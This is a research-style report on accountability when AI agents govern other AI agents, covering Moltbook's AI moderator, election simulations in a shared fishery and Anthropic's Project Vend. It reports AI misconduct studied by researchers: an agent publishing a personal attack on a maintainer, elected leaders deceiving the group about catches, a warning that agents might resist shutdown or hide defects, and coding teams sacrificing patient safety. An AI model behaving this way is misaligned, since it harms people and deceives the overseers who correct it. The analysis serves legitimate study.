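# Accountability when AI agents govern communities of other AI agents

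## What accountability means when AI agents govern AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions through software tools, often over many steps without a person approving each one. Some online spaces have AI agents as members, and in some of these another AI agent acts as moderator, removing posts, banning members and applying the rules. One current example is Moltbook, a social network for agents that its founder's own agent moderates. When an AI moderator makes a bad decision, it is less clear who should answer for it, and how, than when a human moderator does.

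In a hypothetical forum for trading second-hand cameras, only AI agents post. Each member is somebody's assistant, which lists equipment, asks about its condition and haggles over the price. The administrator is also an agent. A small company rents the server, chose the model that runs the administrator and wrote the administrator's instructions. The administrator is the *governing agent*, an AI agent with power to set or apply rules over other agents in a shared space. The assistants are *governed agents*, which are subject to those rules. An agent's *owner* is the person or organisation it acts for. The company is the *host*, which runs the space and its servers and can therefore change what any agent can do there. In this forum the host also owns the governing agent, but a governing agent's host and owner can be different.

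How much an owner has at stake depends on the community's design. *Bit-politeia* (2026), a proposal for a blockchain-based community, would let residents take part in community affairs only through an agent they have authorised. Expelling an agent would therefore also shut out its owner, at least until the owner could authorise another.

### When a group of agents is a community

In plenty of software, one agent directs others without raising these questions of accountability. In a typical coding system, a planner agent divides up a task, an executor writes the code and a reviewer checks it. The planner has power over the executor, but nobody expects the executor to have a right of appeal.

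Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, explain the difference through four properties that a population of agents needs before it counts as a society:

- **Individualised objectives.** Each agent can pursue its own interests, or its owner's, even against those of the other agents or of the system. The objectives may be identical, as when every trader wants profit, so long as each agent pursues its own.
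- **Rules and governance.** Shared constraints determine what agents may do, what they can see, how conflicts end and what follows a violation.
- **Autonomy.** The agents themselves make most of the decisions, even if an owner sets the goal.
- **Scale and complexity.** A large population interacts over time and produces collective patterns that no single member explains.

The coding team does not meet the criterion of individualised objectives, because its agents have different jobs but one purpose. If the planner throws away the executor's work, any loss falls on the owner who set up the team. On the camera forum, by contrast, a ban means that the banned agent's owner loses sales, and that owner did not help choose the administrator.

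Autonomy also matters, because it affects where a complaint can go. Conventional trading algorithms interact at scale, under rules and for competing firms, but they execute fixed strategies, so Lee and colleagues regard them as a society of the firms that run them. A complaint about such an algorithm can go straight to the firm. Scale seems to matter least for accountability, because an assistant can be wrongly banned even from a forum of twelve assistants with twelve owners, which may be too small to count as a society.

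No full society of agents exists yet by this standard. Moltbook is large enough, but its public record does not show how much owners steer their agents' posts, which affects who should answer for them.

### Accountability as a relation

Much recent work on AI accountability borrows its definition from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union and wanted a definition narrow enough to check against the facts. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum is a person or body, such as a parliament, a court or an auditor. The rest of this report calls it an "accountability forum" to distinguish it from an online message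 board.

Under this definition, publishing all its decisions makes an administrator transparent but not accountable, because publication alone does not oblige anyone in particular to examine them. Consulting members before a rule passes is participation rather than accountability, which looks back at conduct. An administrator that gives reasons only when it chooses to is not accountable either, because it has no obligation to give them. The definition requires only that consequences be possible. Bovens preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman often has no power to punish but still obtains redress, and because some accountability forums work by blocking or amending a decision.

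He also noted that the direction of account-giving has reversed. William I of England made landowners give the crown a count of their possessions, whereas citizens now expect the authorities to account to them. A ban from the camera forum can involve both directions. The administrator calls a member to account for its posts, and someone else may then call the administrator to account for the ban. A host can easily build one of these relations without the other.

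*Accountability* is the obligation to answer for conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. It differs from *legitimacy*, which is the right to exercise power over others. An agent can have that power, or be believed to have the right to it, without being legitimate. Accountability also differs from *oversight*, which means that people watch a governing agent and can step in before, during or after a decision. A host that reads every log and can switch the administrator off has oversight, but it may owe the members no explanation. People who discuss agent communities do not always separate these terms. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (2026) found that people on the forum r/moltbook framed oversight around legitimacy, trust and identity.

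### One ban, step by step

Suppose an owner is selling a camera collection, and the owner's assistant posts forty listings in an hour. The administrator classes this as spam and bans the account. The listings were genuine and the rules allowed them, so the ban is a *false positive*, meaning the administrator judged permitted conduct to be a violation. The owner asks for an explanation of the decision.

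An AI administrator can explain a decision by giving a reason and a log of what it did. The stated reason is easy to produce but hard to rely on. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to choose between candidates and name what a rejected candidate's profile lacked. In about 32% of the specific rejections, the profile contained what the model said was missing. Rastogi then added facts that were actually missing and asked again. In one run, this changed the choice more than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but a run on three other models did not reproduce the effect.

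Larger models probably do better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models proposed edits that should change their own answers, and the edits worked 12 percentage points more often with each doubling in model size. Rastogi's figure is therefore a poor guide to a forum run on a frontier model, but it still justifies testing a stated reason before accepting it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) offers a usable test, which is to change one factor and check whether the explanation mentions it if and only if the decision changes. The host could rerun the ban decision with an older account. If the rerun doesn't produce a ban and the stated reason never mentioned account age, the reason was incomplete at best.

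A log is more reliable evidence, but it covers less. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that breaks an agent's task into separate requirements and, for each one, compares what the agent treated as settled with the evidence in the log. Human and automated evaluators rated the resulting explanations more faithful than those from a model simply prompted to explain the same log. On the camera forum, the method might show that the administrator banned the account for duplicate listings after opening only four of them. No log can show whether forty listings in an hour should count as spam, because that is a question about the rule.

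Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, defend relying on stated reasons on different grounds. They argue that an accountability forum judges the explanation an actor offers, and that it has no access to a human official's inner workings either. That is a fair point, but their experiments complicate it. Fine-tuning three models on norm-breaking examples shifted the models' justifications from safety towards self-interest. System prompts, the standing instructions a deployer writes, could suppress or bring out the same pattern. The company behind the camera forum writes the administrator's system prompt, so it also influences the reasons the administrator gives.

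*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) describes how questioning might work among software agents. In its fictional earthquake relief scenario, a human operator asks a delivery robot why supplies came late. The robot answers that its map was missing an obstacle. The operator asks why it did not request a new mapping flight, and learns that a rule allowed one only when the map was at least a day old. The operator then changes the rule. The questioning found the fault even though no robot had misbehaved. However, one operator supervises all the robots in this scenario. Cranefield and Oren expect longer and less predictable debates where agents serve different organisations and hold different norms.

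It is also unclear what is answering when an AI administrator explains a decision. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, points out that a call to a language model often keeps no memory unless developers build continuity around it. The administrator that explains Monday's decision on Tuesday may be a new run of the model, which reads Monday's log and reconstructs a reason rather than remembering one. Asking again may not establish the real reason, because the same model given the same input can produce different outputs and explanations (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026).

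**Consequences.** Bovens's definition fits AI agents worst on this point. A human moderator knows beforehand that abusing the role can mean losing the job and some reputation. DeBardeleben argues that an AI system faces nothing equivalent. Engineers can retrain it, restrict it or shut it down, but these are repairs to a product, and the real consequences fall on the people and institutions around it. He calls this "accountability asymmetry".

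Accountability is harder when agents can be copied. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a developer whose "Model A" has been sanctioned, and who could release a "Model A.1" with slightly altered parameters and a clean record. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model. In the model, reputation keeps an agent honest only if the future business it would lose, the cost of starting again and any financial penalty together outweigh what it could gain by cheating once. When new identities are easy to get, the agent loses less future business and starting again costs less.

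*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) makes the opposing case. It argues that agents pursue goals and adapt to obstacles, so a penalty that gets in the way of an agent's goals should change its behaviour, whether or not it feels anything. But the penalty has to reach the right target. If one of two identical twins always takes the blame for both, punishing her does not deter a sister who does not care about her. The law would therefore need to know which human is behind an agent ("thin" identity) and which collection of software shares a single set of goals ("thick" identity). The effect of even a well-aimed penalty depends on what the agent wants. In the simulated society of *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), an agent instructed to create conflict kept offending through 54 sanctions. DeBardeleben also warns that an agent with a strong interest in its own survival might resist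 shutdown or hide its defects.

Consequences can do more than deter. Cranefield and Oren adopt four remedies from research on public services: correcting the error, compensating the person harmed, sanctioning whoever was responsible, and guaranteeing that the failure will not recur. Only the sanction depends on its target minding it. The host of the camera forum can reinstate the account, refund the owner's fees and require a person's approval for any ban over posting volume. These would be real consequences in Bovens's sense, but they depend on the host being willing to act or on someone being able to compel the host.

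### Who can demand an answer

Four kinds of accountability forum could call a governing agent to account. On the camera forum, unless its rules or the law provide otherwise, their positions would be roughly these:

| Accountability forum | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Governed agents | Public posts, removal notices, any reasons the administrator publishes | Question the decision, object in public, stop cooperating, vote if the rules allow it |
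| Owners | Their own agent's records and the notices it received | Complain to the host, give their agent new instructions, withdraw it |
| Host | The administrator's instructions, all accounts, every log it chose to keep | Reverse the ban, change the instructions or the model, switch the administrator off |
| Outside parties, such as regulators or people harmed | Public posts, plus internal records if the host hands them over or the law compels it | Investigate, bring a legal claim, create publicity |

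Only the host can both see and change nearly everything. It is also the least independent of the four, because it chose the administrator's model and wrote its instructions, so in judging the administrator it partly judges itself. A platform governance researcher interviewed for *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) raised the same problem, saying that platforms decide for themselves what counts as a violation, which makes their own rules a doubtful basis for holding them to account.

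Governed agents are better placed to ask questions than to impose consequences. They are present when the ban happens and could read a long log in seconds, but they can put pressure on the host by threatening to leave the forum only if their owners allow it and the host wants them to stay. Owners bear the loss, but may learn of the ban only from the banned assistant.

Outside parties can find it hardest to hold anyone accountable, because they may not know whom to ask. Nguyen and colleagues examine a case involving OpenClaw, an open-source system for running agents. An OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library, and a maintainer rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. The agent had a human-seeming identity on several sites, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person operating it.

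## Moltbook, a site moderated by its founder's AI agent

Moltbook is modelled on the discussion site Reddit, but only AI agents are meant to post, comment and vote, while people may read. Matt Schlicht, a technology entrepreneur whose company Octane AI sells AI agents to online shops, launched it on 28 January 2026. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, he bought a small computer, installed the agent software OpenClaw on it and named his agent Clawd Clawderberg, after Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He described the site he wanted, and the agent built it. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI's latest Pandora's box* that Schlicht wanted the agent to have a purpose beyond "managing to-dos or answering emails".

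Schlicht then put his agent, Clawd Clawderberg, in charge of running the site. This made Clawd Clawderberg the governing agent and Schlicht both its owner and the host.

### The moderator and its rules

Schlicht said that Clawd Clawderberg welcomed new members, made announcements, deleted spam and shadow-banned accounts that abused the site. A shadow ban hides an account's posts from everyone else without notifying the account.

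The agent had few written rules to apply at first. SecureMolt's *Moltbook*, an undated blog post and a weak source, describes a site with no formal content policy and little moderation beyond spam filtering. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence by comparing 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files from 30 January to 5 March. One file describes what an agent can do on Moltbook. Another is a checklist that agents download and carry out, every few hours at first and every 30 minutes from 5 February. A third file, which contains rules, appeared only after the launch.

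These files differ from the rules page of a human forum, because they become part of each member's own instructions. The host can therefore change what members do as well as what it permits. Zerhoudi and colleagues measured activity before and after each change, usually over seven days on either side:

| Date (2026) | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
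| 8 February | New agents limited to 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 new community in their first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Cryptocurrency posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day, but their share only from 40.5% to 35.7% |
| 25 February | Maths puzzle before a post becomes visible, and looser rules on following other agents | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day, and the share flagged as spam from 8.3% to 15.6% |
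| About 1 March | New checklist, with an instruction not to post merely because time has passed | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard constraints work and soft guidance does not. The evidence for this is mixed. The study had no comparison group, and two of the changes happened together on 25 February, so the puzzle may not have caused the extra spam. The cryptocurrency ban and the instruction against needless posting were sentences in a file rather than technical blocks, yet large drops followed both. The result of adding upvoting to the checklist fits their conclusion better, since the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%.

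Some of this enforcement needed no judgement from a moderator. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces the instructions its researchers gave their Moltbook agents, which include a warning that ten failed puzzles lead to suspension. Submolts, the site's individual communities, also have owners and moderators who enforce local norms, according to *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026). Clawd Clawderberg was therefore one of several sources of enforcement, and nobody outside the site can tell how much of it the agent did.

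### Registered and active accounts

Five days after Schlicht began work, Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reproduces a later screenshot of the homepage showing more than 2.8 million. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.31 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 27 January to 9 March and found only about 120,000 active agents, roughly 4% of the homepage figure. About 34,000 were active on the busiest day, 11 February.

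The site averaged around 33,000 posts a day over those 40 days, with a peak of almost 149,000. Of the agents that had posted or commented at least five times, 93% had stopped more than two days before data collection ended. A ban matters less once an account's owner has abandoned it, so the threat of one probably had little effect on many of these agents.

### Whether members kept order themselves

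On Reddit, members do much of the moderation by downvoting bad posts. Moltbook copied the voting buttons, but its agents rarely downvoted. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 19,340 downvotes and 3.16 million upvotes on posts, so downvotes made up about 0.6% of votes, compared with the usual 10–20% on Reddit. The 6.7 million comments received a total of 1,084 downvotes.

Open disagreement was just as rare. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a classifier to label how each comment related to the message above it, and found conflict in 0.01% of cases and no argumentative connection in 65%. The classifier was trained on human debates and may miss the ways agents object to each other. However, *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result by looking at emotions. Anger was the leading emotion in only 63 of 232,000 posts from 27 January to 7 February.

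Manik and Wang read the site more favourably. Their study of 39,026 posts found that 18.4% contained language prompting other agents to act (a figure also cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, 2026) and that toxic replies were rare. They took this as a sign that the agents regulated themselves. But toxic replies would also be rare if agents seldom responded to what they read, and the later data on comments fit that explanation better. *Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of real disapproval. It studied 44,411 posts made before 1 February and found that posts openly asking for unsafe actions consistently attracted downvotes, although upvotes in the largest communities outnumbered downvotes by more than 100 to 1.

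Much harmful material stayed on the site. Jiang and colleagues labelled the posts with a language model, which they had checked against human labels on 381 of them. They classed about 19% as toxic, manipulative or malicious. In one hour on 31 January, two-thirds of new posts were harmful by their measure. *No Agent's Land* gives a similar overall figure of 18.28%. Zerhoudi and colleagues report 27.6% for a much larger set of 2.5 million posts and comments.

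Some of the apparent decline in safety probably comes from the change in labelling method. Zerhoudi and colleagues labelled each item by its similarity to examples from Jiang and colleagues' earlier study, and the two methods give very different results on some topics. Jiang and colleagues rated 40% of political posts safe, while Zerhoudi and colleagues rated 0.2% of political items safe.

The finding on repeat offenders depends less on the exact percentage. Ten accounts produced about a fifth of the harmful items that Zerhoudi and colleagues identified. Those ten received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. One posted 7,331 harmful items and almost nothing that the classifier labeled harmless. A human moderator who sorted accounts by volume would have found it quickly.

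### Who was behind the posts

A few accounts also produced much of the ordinary traffic. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), dated 7 February, examined 91,792 posts and 405,707 comments by 22,020 agents. Four accounts had written 32% of the comments, and their pattern of 12-second gaps suggested a single operator. Jiang and colleagues found one agent that posted 4,535 near-identical messages less than ten seconds apart.

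Li also tried to separate agents that acted on their own from those that people were prompting. An OpenClaw agent wakes on a schedule, so its posts should be evenly spaced unless someone intervenes. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average length. A result below 0.5 suggested an agent running on schedule, and a result above 1.0 suggested a person stepping in. Of the 7,807 agents with at least three posts, 27% scored below 0.5 and 37% scored above 1.0. Li could not trace any of six viral episodes, including the agents' invented religion, to a clearly autonomous agent.

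Software can also post irregularly, which weakens this test. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents that were still posting near the end of their study. They took it as a sign of automation, because many of these agents acted in bursts with less than a minute between actions. Li's 37% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of agents that people were steering.

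Li's second test used a shutdown at the start of February, when Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and every agent needed new login credentials afterwards. Irregular posters made up 88% of those who returned in the first six hours, against 37% overall. This suggests that attentive people ran those accounts, though not that they wrote each post. Brach and colleagues cite peaks in activity during North American and European business hours as a further sign of human involvement.

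It matters to a moderator whether a scam post came from the agent or its owner. An owner who dictated the scam should answer for it, but if the agent produced it unprompted, the remedy may be to change the agent's instructions. Clawd Clawderberg, the site's AI moderator, would have seen the same text in both cases.

### The exposed database

A security failure caused the shutdown. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a misconfigured database that let outsiders read and change all of the platform's data. The database held private messages, 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which agents use to prove their identity. 404 Media reported that anyone could take control of any agent and post as it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More*, outsiders could also edit existing posts without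 logging in.

If Clawd Clawderberg banned an account for a fraudulent post in the last days of January, the account's owner might have had nothing to do with the post. A stranger could have written it with a stolen token or altered an innocent post afterwards. The ban would then have punished the wrong person, and the stranger could have continued through any of the other accounts. A log of the moderator's decisions in the same database would not have reliably shown who was responsible, since an intruder could have changed it too. If the moderator made its announcements through an ordinary account, an intruder could also have forged those.

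This means that nobody can safely attribute a post from that period to the account named on it, a problem that the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* calls attribution ambiguity. None of this shows how often anyone impersonated an agent.

New tokens fixed that vulnerability, but they did not identify who was responsible for each account. Wiz found that about 17,000 people had registered the 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 each. Wiz's head of threat exposure wrote in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026) that the platform could not distinguish an AI agent from a person running a script. Moltbook later tried to keep people out with maths puzzles, but these did not identify the agents' owners either.

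Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 linked accounts on the social network X, nearly all of them controlling a single agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. That conclusion is too strong, because one person can open many X accounts, and 71% of the linked accounts had neither a profile picture nor a biography. An owner whose agent lost its account could probably return easily under a new name.

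### The sale to Meta

Meta acquired Moltbook in March 2026. In December 2026 the site was still running as part of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that develops the Muse models. One man with a small computer used to host the site, and now a large company does. The site has also revised its terms of service, which mainly concern liability.

The studies described here cover Moltbook under Schlicht, before this change. The longest ends on 9 March, and its findings may not hold for the site under Meta.

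### Who could hold the moderator to account

The actor is the easiest part of Bovens's definition to identify on Moltbook. In February 2026, anyone with a complaint about a shadow ban knew that Clawd Clawderberg moderated the site and that Schlicht owned both the agent and the site. But an owner whose agent stopped getting replies could not easily tell whether the moderator had hidden its posts, a puzzle had left them pending, or other agents had ignored them. It was normal to get no replies, since about 60% of all posts received no comment.

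Shadow bans came with no explanation almost by design, since a member that receives no notice does not know there is a decision to ask about. The puzzles were fairer in this respect, because the site's reply to each post showed whether the agent had to solve one, and the penalty for repeated failure was known in advance.

Agents and reporters could ask about moderation, but nobody had to respond. Platformer mentions that agents set up a community for reporting faults in Moltbook, where they could also have complained about moderation. There is no sign that Schlicht or his agent had to reply there. Lichtenberg notes that Octane AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Schlicht could question the agent or read whatever records it kept, but he would have been judging partly his own work, as any host does, and he did not have to report the result to anyone.

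Schlicht could presumably have changed the agent's instructions or switched it off. There is no public case of him doing either because of a bad moderation decision, or of him restoring an account that the agent had wrongly banned. The best-documented consequence on the site fell on the member agents, which all lost access after the security failure until their owners noticed and reconnected them.

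The most important gap in the evidence is that no log of the moderator's decisions is public, and there may never have been one. The data that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected mark 10% of posts as spam and include a field for deletion, but the fields they describe do not show who made each decision or under which rule. Without that information, nobody can calculate how many of Clawd Clawderberg's bans were false positives, or how much worse the site would have been without the agent. The number of shadow bans is unknown, as are the agent's instructions and whether Schlicht ever overruled it. It is also unclear whether Clawd Clawderberg still moderates Moltbook now that Meta owns the site.

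## How an agent gains authority: appointment and election

Clawd Clawderberg became Moltbook's moderator because its owner gave it the job. Appointment is the simplest route to authority, since whoever controls the server can give an agent the power to delete posts or ban accounts. Members of a community could instead elect the governing agent. The evidence on elections comes mainly from simulations, the most detailed of which concerns fish in a lake. These simulations may be a poor guide to agents with real owners.

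### The shared fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which AI agents share a resource that they can use up. In its fishery version, five agents fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and the game ends. From a full lake, the five agents can take 10 tons each every month, because the 50 tons left behind double to 100. But each agent can earn more that month by taking more, so the group needs to agree on limits and keep to them.

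No agent governs this version. After each harvest, a neutral moderator called the "Mayor" announces each agent's actual catch, and the agents discuss it. The best model of 2024, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for a full 12 months in 53% of runs, averaged over the fishery and two similar scenarios. Adding one greedy newcomer cut this to 33%. Those success rates are out of date, but the newcomer's effect is relevant to the elections because it shows how much damage a selfish member can do without holding office.

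### One month under an elected leader

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections to the fishery and called the result AgentElect. A standard group has four voters, who have neutral instructions, and four candidates. Each candidate has a personality based on social value orientation, a psychological measure of how people weigh their own gains against other people's. Altruistic candidates give up their own catch for others, and prosocial ones want everyone to do well. Individualistic candidates care only about their own catch, while competitive ones also want the others to do worse.

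A month, or cycle, runs as follows:

1. Each candidate writes an agenda that covers its principles, its fishing quotas and how it would enforce them.
2. The voters read the agendas in random order and vote. The candidate with the most votes wins, and chance decides ties.
3. All eight agents privately choose how much to catch. They know the winner's agenda but do not have to follow it.
4. The leader sees how much each agent really caught and how much fish is left, and writes a report for the others.
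5. The leader opens a discussion of up to 50 messages, and the agents then reflect on what they have learned.

A new election then starts the next cycle, and a run lasts up to six cycles. The leader's main advantage comes in the fourth step, when only the leader sees the true catches and can misreport them to the group. In GovSim, the Mayor announces the true catches. The instructions asked agents to be honest in half of the runs, and in the other half allowed them to conceal their reasoning and manipulate what they told the group.

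The leader has little other power, since it cannot limit catches or collect fines. In one discussion, an altruistic leader proposed a quota of 4.1 tons per agent. A losing candidate that had caught 20 tons the month before asked for 6 tons. Several voters backed this request in almost identical words, and the group settled on 5.5.

To judge these quotas, it helps to know how much the agents can safely take. If *k* agents each catch *x* tons from a stock of *S*, then *S* − *kx* tons remain. These grow by a factor ρ, and the lake is full again if the result equals its capacity *M*. Solving for *x* gives the sustainable catch per agent:

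*x* = max(0, (*S* × ρ − *M*) / (*k* × ρ))

The maximum covers months when the lake could not refill even if nobody fished. With a full lake of 100 tons, a growth factor of 2 and eight agents, each agent's catch is (200 − 100) / 16, or 6.25 tons. With twenty agents, it is 2.5 tons.

In AgentElect the growth factor varies at random between 1 and 3, so 6.25 tons is the right catch only for an average month. Good months do not make up for bad ones, because the lake cannot hold more than 100 tons. If each agent takes 6.25 tons from a full lake, the next month starts with 87.5 tons on average.

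### What the elections changed

Faulkner and colleagues ran 640 simulations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all now old models. They compared groups with elected leaders to groups with no leader and groups with one fixed leader for the whole run. Elected leadership raised welfare, meaning the group's total catch, by 55.4% and survival time by 128.6% compared with no leader. The gains over fixed leaders were 16.7% for welfare and 35.5% for survival time.

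The paper's detailed results give a less favourable picture. They cover eight combinations of model, group size and honest or deceptive instructions. Weighting these equally, elected groups caught about 43% more than leaderless groups and lasted about 58% longer. In two of the eight combinations, the leaderless groups lasted slightly longer. The averages also show how much depends on who the fixed leader is:

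| Leadership | Total catch (tons) | Cycles survived (of 6) | Equality (1 = equal catches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 3.0 | 0.78 |
| Elected | 172 | 4.7 | 0.74 |
| Fixed, all four types | 150 | 3.6 | 0.85 |
| Fixed, prosocial | 188 | 5.5 | 0.92 |
| Fixed, altruistic | 170 | 5.3 | 0.88 |
| Fixed, individualistic | 141 | 2.6 | 0.81 |
| Fixed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0.78 |

Elected leaders outperformed fixed leaders on average, largely because the fixed average includes competitive leaders, under whom the lake nearly always collapsed in the first month. Excluding them reduces the elected groups' advantage in total catch from about 14% to 3%. A fixed prosocial leader did better than elected leaders in seven of the eight combinations. In the honest GPT-4o runs, for example, it scored 220.62 against 178.55. Equality was also lower in the elected groups (0.79 against 0.97 in those runs),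 because competitive candidates took large catches while altruists took very little.

Faulkner and colleagues argue that elections reduce the risk of being stuck with a bad leader, but that the group gives up some of what an ideal appointee would achieve. As a rough estimate from the averages, if an appointee might be either prosocial or competitive, the host would need to be about 82% sure of getting the prosocial one for appointment to give a larger expected catch than election.

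That estimate assumes that the host appoints blindly, but it doesn't have to. The selfish candidates in AgentElect were easy to identify. In the sample agendas, an individualistic candidate said its main goal was to catch as many fish as possible. Another, which was allowed to deceive, still wrote that it would look for ways to bend the rules "without getting caught". The voters noticed, and often gave competitive candidates no votes. A host that read the same agendas could have rejected the same candidates. The results therefore show that agents can avoid a candidate that admits to being selfish, which is much easier than spotting one that hides it.

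The design also makes it hard to credit voting for the elected groups' results. Elected groups contained four agents with special personalities, fixed-leader groups had one and leaderless groups had none. Some of these agents barely fished, which helps preserve a lake whoever wins the election. In the honest runs with twenty GPT-4.1 agents, altruistic candidates in balanced groups caught only 0.31 tons per cycle. A better comparison would keep the same four candidates and choose the leader at random.

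Some elections had one prosocial candidate, two individualistic ones and one competitive one. Including a competitive candidate did not by itself ruin these groups. In the honest runs with eight GPT-4.1 agents, they caught 218 tons, more than any other type of group. Groups with mostly generous candidates preserved the lake in every run but caught only 122 tons, probably because they left more fish than the lake needed to refill.

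Permission to deceive did more damage. The same competitive-leaning groups fell from 218 to 134 tons with GPT-4.1 and from 171 to 122 with GPT-4o, and only one in ten of the GPT-4o runs survived all six cycles. With Gemini they fell only from 214 to 195. Across all elections among eight GPT-4.1 agents, deception removed the survival benefit of electing a leader, as groups with elected leaders lasted 3.33 cycles and leaderless groups 3.40.

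### Why selfish leaders did better on Mars

An earlier simulation seems to contradict the preference for generous leaders. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen, 2025), five AI players ran a settlement in the game Port of Mars. Each round, players divide their time between maintaining the settlement and collecting resources for themselves. The settlement survives if its condition stays above zero for nine rounds, and the player with the most points wins.

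The researchers named one player as leader in its own prompt, in the other players' prompts, or in both. Survival rates fell as the leader became more altruistic. Selfish leaders may have done well by telling others to make sacrifices while avoiding those sacrifices themselves. One told the group that "the Port's health comes first" but privately planned to contribute a minimal amount. An altruistic player already contributed close to its maximum, so it had little more to give as leader.

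The different results probably come from four differences in set-up:

- A selfish player on Mars harms the group by contributing too little, and others can make up the shortfall. A selfish agent in the fishery can take half the lake in one month.
- The Mars group always contained the same five personalities, so changing the leader did not change the membership. In AgentElect's fixed-leader groups, a competitive leader also brought a competitive fisher into the group.
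- The most selfish player on Mars was only just inside the competitive range of the scale, whereas AgentElect drew competitive leaders from the whole of that range.
- The Mars leader had a title and a chance to persuade. It did not write an agenda, win a vote or control the report on what others had done.

The second difference makes Port of Mars the cleaner test of leadership, and it found only a small benefit. When everyone knew who the leader was, the settlement survived in about 83% of games on average, compared with 81% in similar games without a leader. When only the leader knew, or everyone except the leader knew, the figure was about 67%. An agent's authority may therefore depend on both the agent and the others knowing about it, but the study gives little evidence that having a leader works better than ordinary discussion.

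### Appointed managers

Outside simulations, people usually appoint the agent in charge. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is a well-documented case. In the first phase, an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's office and lost money, partly because staff talked it into discounts. For the second phase, the researchers appointed another agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Cash set sales targets, and Cash's rules required Claudius to get approval for all financial decisions.

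The number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. However, Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the revenue from a sale, whereas a discount gives up only part. The shop began to make money, but Anthropic suspects this happened in spite of the chief executive. Better tools and a requirement to check prices and delivery times before quoting them seem to have helped more.

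Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses. When an engineer proposed a contract to fix the price of onions in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead. A staff member had to point out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Putting one agent in authority over another may add little protection if both make the same mistakes.

Cash's authority was also easy to dispute. While staff were voting on a name for the new chief executive, one person persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name. Claudius then mistook the vote on a name for an election of the chief executive and announced that a human employee had won. The project's overseers had to restore Cash to the job.

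When Wall Street Journal journalists tested the system, a reporter forged board minutes suspending Cash's power to approve decisions, according to Joanna Stern's account, republished by To Vima. Claudius told Cash about the suspension, and Cash accepted it after some discussion. Everything in the machine then became free. Although Cash's appointment was real, neither agent could reliably tell who had the right to end it. A host could reduce this risk by storing the governing agent's powers in software permissions, which a forged document cannot change.

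**Naming a safety lead.** *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that a narrower appointment worked better. Its software teams had a manager agent and eight coding agents. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would have cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. The agents had to choose between safety and cost.

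Teams tended to sacrifice safety more than a single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. Each coder concentrated on its own part, and often nobody tested the whole program or fixed the harm that testing revealed.

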